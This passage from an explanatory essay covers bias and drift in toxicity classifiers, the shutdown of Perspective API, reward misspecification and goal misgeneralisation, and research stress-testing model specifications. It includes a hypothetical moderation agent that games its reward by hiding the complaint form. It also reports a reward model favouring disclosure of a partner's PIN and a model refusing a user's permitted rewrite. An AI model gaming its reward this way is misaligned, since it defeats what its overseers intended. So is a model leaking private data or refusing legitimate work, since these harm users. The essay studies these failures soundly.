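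These methods used labels from Jigsaw's comments. Xu and colleagues excluded comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, because agreement on them was low. They would have excluded the remark about the grown-ups, which four out of ten annotators called toxic. Models trained on the remaining comments still scored such remarks, but without training on the cases that divided people most.

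Severe damage to a model can also raise its loss only slightly. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter on a model's output accepts each text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n for a text of n tokens. If a filter rejected 99% of texts about actresses, the loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.046 per token, little more than 1% of the loss on such sentences, even though the system would have almost stopped writing about actresses. So although a large rise in loss for one group is a warning sign, a system may still be unfair to a group when the rise is small.

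The automatic grader's scores could also show a bias that human ratings did not. After strict filtering, Perspective rated continuations of prompts in African American English as toxic more often than continuations of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters gave the two groups average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error for samples of 100.

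The models in these experiments are small and old by today's standards. Later research suggests that the problem with dialect persists but has become harder to measure. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and replies machine-translated into African American English. The models' choices matched the reference preferences about 4 percentage points less often on the translations than on the originals. In one case, when someone asked for their partner's iPhone PIN, a reward model preferred a refusal if the question was in mainstream English but the reply "1234" if it was in the dialect.

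All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream English versions than to the translations into African American English. But on pairs of texts written by people, only six scored mainstream English significantly higher, while nine scored African American English higher. The translations' lower scores may therefore be partly due to awkward wording, since speakers of the dialect had rated them as only moderately natural. However, the human-written texts had no prompts, which makes their reward model scores hard to interpret.

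In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) question whether removing toxic text is the best approach. They trained models with one billion parameters on clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. With 10% toxic data, a model's average toxicity on one set of prompts rose from 41 to 50 out of 100, but it became easier to reduce by adjusting the model's internal activity. A weak adjustment lowered it to 16, compared with 36 for a model trained only on clean text and adjusted in the same way.

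Li and colleagues think that seeing more toxic text helps a model separate toxicity from other concepts, so that developers can suppress it with less damage to those concepts. They defined toxicity as Perspective does and also used Perspective to grade the output. Many of their prompts concerned minorities, but they did not measure whether the models became worse at predicting or continuing text about minorities. A fair comparison with the 2021 results would need human raters and the same tests of dialect and identity terms.

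*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) proposes using a language model to rewrite the toxic parts of a training document and keep the rest. This should preserve more text than deleting whole documents, but the rewriting model still has to decide which parts are toxic. If it treats a reclaimed slur or a dialect as toxic, it will keep the document but replace the author's wording.

### A measure that changed and then closed

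Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years, often without telling its users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used it to rescore the unchanged RealToxicityPrompts texts in February 2023, more than two years after the dataset's publication. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 in the other direction. The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, although the counts in its table (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

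In April 2023, the researchers also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for only about six months. The toxicity results of 13 models changed, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. The share of toxic outputs from one OpenAI model fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and the model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The models at the top hardly moved. Many models had nearly equal scores, so even a small change in the measure could reorder them.

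Retraining may well have improved Perspective, for example by reducing its errors on identity terms, but it made comparisons between new and old scores misleading. A researcher who scored a new model with Perspective in 2023 and copied an older model's score from a 2020 paper could mistake Perspective's improvement for progress in detoxification. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the outputs at the same time and recording the date.

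That remedy will soon be unavailable, because Perspective API will remain in service only until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so some comparisons can continue. But nobody will be able to use Perspective to score a new model's output, and without access to Perspective's underlying model, outside researchers can't trace the source of its errors.

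Replacements can have the same problems. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so reproduces Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Models that read a policy let researchers supply their own definition, but benchmark results then depend on the policy's wording as well as the model's version. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that a successor be versioned and independent of the systems it evaluates.

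### Reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, describe two similar faults. Reward misspecification, a failure of "outer alignment", occurs when the reward used in training doesn't match what the developers want. The score that penalised identity terms is an example. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system earns high reward in training but pursues a different goal in new situations. This can happen even if the reward was correct for every training example.

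Goal misgeneralisation closely resembles underspecification in a pipeline, as in the toy case, where the pipeline could learn the rule "flag identity terms" from correct labels. In both cases, developers need examples on which the competing rules or goals produce different results.

The parallel between reward misspecification and an underspecified problem is looser. A misspecified reward is wrong about something, as when labels treat a harmless dialect as abuse. But people may not have settled whether mock praise between editors is harassment, so there may be no agreed answer for a reward to get wrong. Training still requires a number for that message, and choosing one trains the model to follow one answer to an open question. A developer who later disagrees with the model's behaviour may call the reward wrong, even though nobody had decided what would have been right.

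The comparison also has a limit, because a classifier does not act or plan. Suppose a site trains an AI agent to deal with harassment and rewards it for reducing complaints. During training, the agent can reduce complaints only by removing abuse, so the goals "remove abuse" and "reduce complaints" earn the same reward. If the site later lets the agent edit pages, an agent with the second goal could hide the complaint form. A classifier that has learned to flag identity terms will mislabel comments, but it can't choose which comments it receives or take a series of steps to improve its score.

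Research on harassment classifiers is therefore good evidence that several rules can fit the same training data and that developers may not notice which one a model has learned, but not that AI systems acquire or pursue goals of their own. The detoxified chatbot is an intermediate case. Training can push it towards the score's errors because it writes the text being scored, but this does not require the chatbot to plan.

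### Written specifications for a model's own conduct

Some developers now state what they want in a document, as sites do with a moderation policy. OpenAI calls its document a model spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges replies by written principles, and those judgements help train the chatbot. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that ambiguity can arise both when people write the principles and when a model applies them, and that this ambiguity then passes into the training signal.

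In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such ambiguity on a large scale. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and had language models write requests in which two of these values conflict. One request asks for a paragraph, without caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. A model given this request has to choose between doing as the user asks and giving the board sound business advice.

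Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers classed a request as high-disagreement if the standard deviation of the ratings for either value was at least 1.5. Most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios.

The researchers designed the scenarios to create conflict, so these figures do not measure how often models diverge on ordinary requests. The twelve models also came from companies with different specifications, so their answers could differ even if every specification were clear. Comparisons among OpenAI's models are more informative, because the company published one specification for them. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 judged whether answers from five OpenAI models, including o3, complied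 with that specification. The judges found a problem with all five answers for 9.7% of the requests where the five models differed most, and for 0.7% of those where they differed least.

Zhang and colleagues interpret cases in which every answer fails as signs of a fault in the specification, such as two principles that no answer can satisfy at once. Their examples support this for some requests. One principle requires models to assume that users have good intentions, while others require them to avoid providing dangerous information, and these can conflict when a user requests such information for research. But five models with similar training could also all break a clear rule, so the number of failures alone doesn't show whether the specification is at fault.

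The judges' disagreement is more direct evidence of open cases, because all three had the same specification, request and answer. Pairs of judges agreed on about 72% of 5,000 answers, compared with about 52% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.42). In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model refused. One judge accepted the refusal because the specification allows a model to push back against requests that do not serve the user's interests. Another considered it a violation because the specification allows users to transform their own material. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations, not oversights.

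Adding rules can settle particular cases but creates more text to interpret. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this point about principles such as "be just", citing Hart's observation that rules of interpretation also need interpretation. It proposes supplementing the principles with human decisions about a varied set of cases. A decision about the Holocaust account, with reasons, would help with similar requests, but someone would still have to judge whether a request to turn the same account into a comic was similar enough.

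### Can models infer what people mean?

A possible reply is that a specification does not have to be complete. People routinely follow incomplete instructions because they know a lot about what others usually want. A capable language model has learned from a large amount of human writing, including arguments about insults, court judgments and apologies, so it may infer what a developer means by "harassment" from a single sentence. Young's claim that no specification of harm can be complete would not refute this reply even if true, because the model would not rely on the specification alone.

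This argument is strongest where the training labels lack examples that are common in ordinary writing. Every identity term in the toy classifier's training data appeared with an insult, but a language model's training data includes millions that don't. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that broad data helps. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity distinguished toxic from harmless text slightly better when the model had trained on 4chan posts as well as clean text. Zhang and colleagues also found that all five OpenAI models complied with the specification on 76% of randomly chosen scenarios, even though each scenario was supposed to contain a conflict.

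But a model can represent a concept well without using it as developers intend. Before any adjustment, Li and colleagues' model with the better representation of toxicity also produced more toxic text. Developers still had to use another signal to steer it away from such text, and that signal could be as flawed as the score in the invented example.

Broad human data also contains more than one answer to contested questions. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI and xAI models efficiency, though all had been trained on vast amounts of human writing. These differences could come from each company's later training, so they don't prove that the models failed to infer what people wanted. But they suggest that training on broad human data leaves developers room to resolve the same conflict in different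 ways.

The twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may interpret specifications more consistently. Even perfect agreement among models would not confirm the optimistic view, because models with similar training could share the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues compared models with one another and with a written text, but not with a large sample of people. In a stronger test, people would judge the cases a specification leaves open, and researchers would check whether models predict both the majority's answer and how many people reject it.
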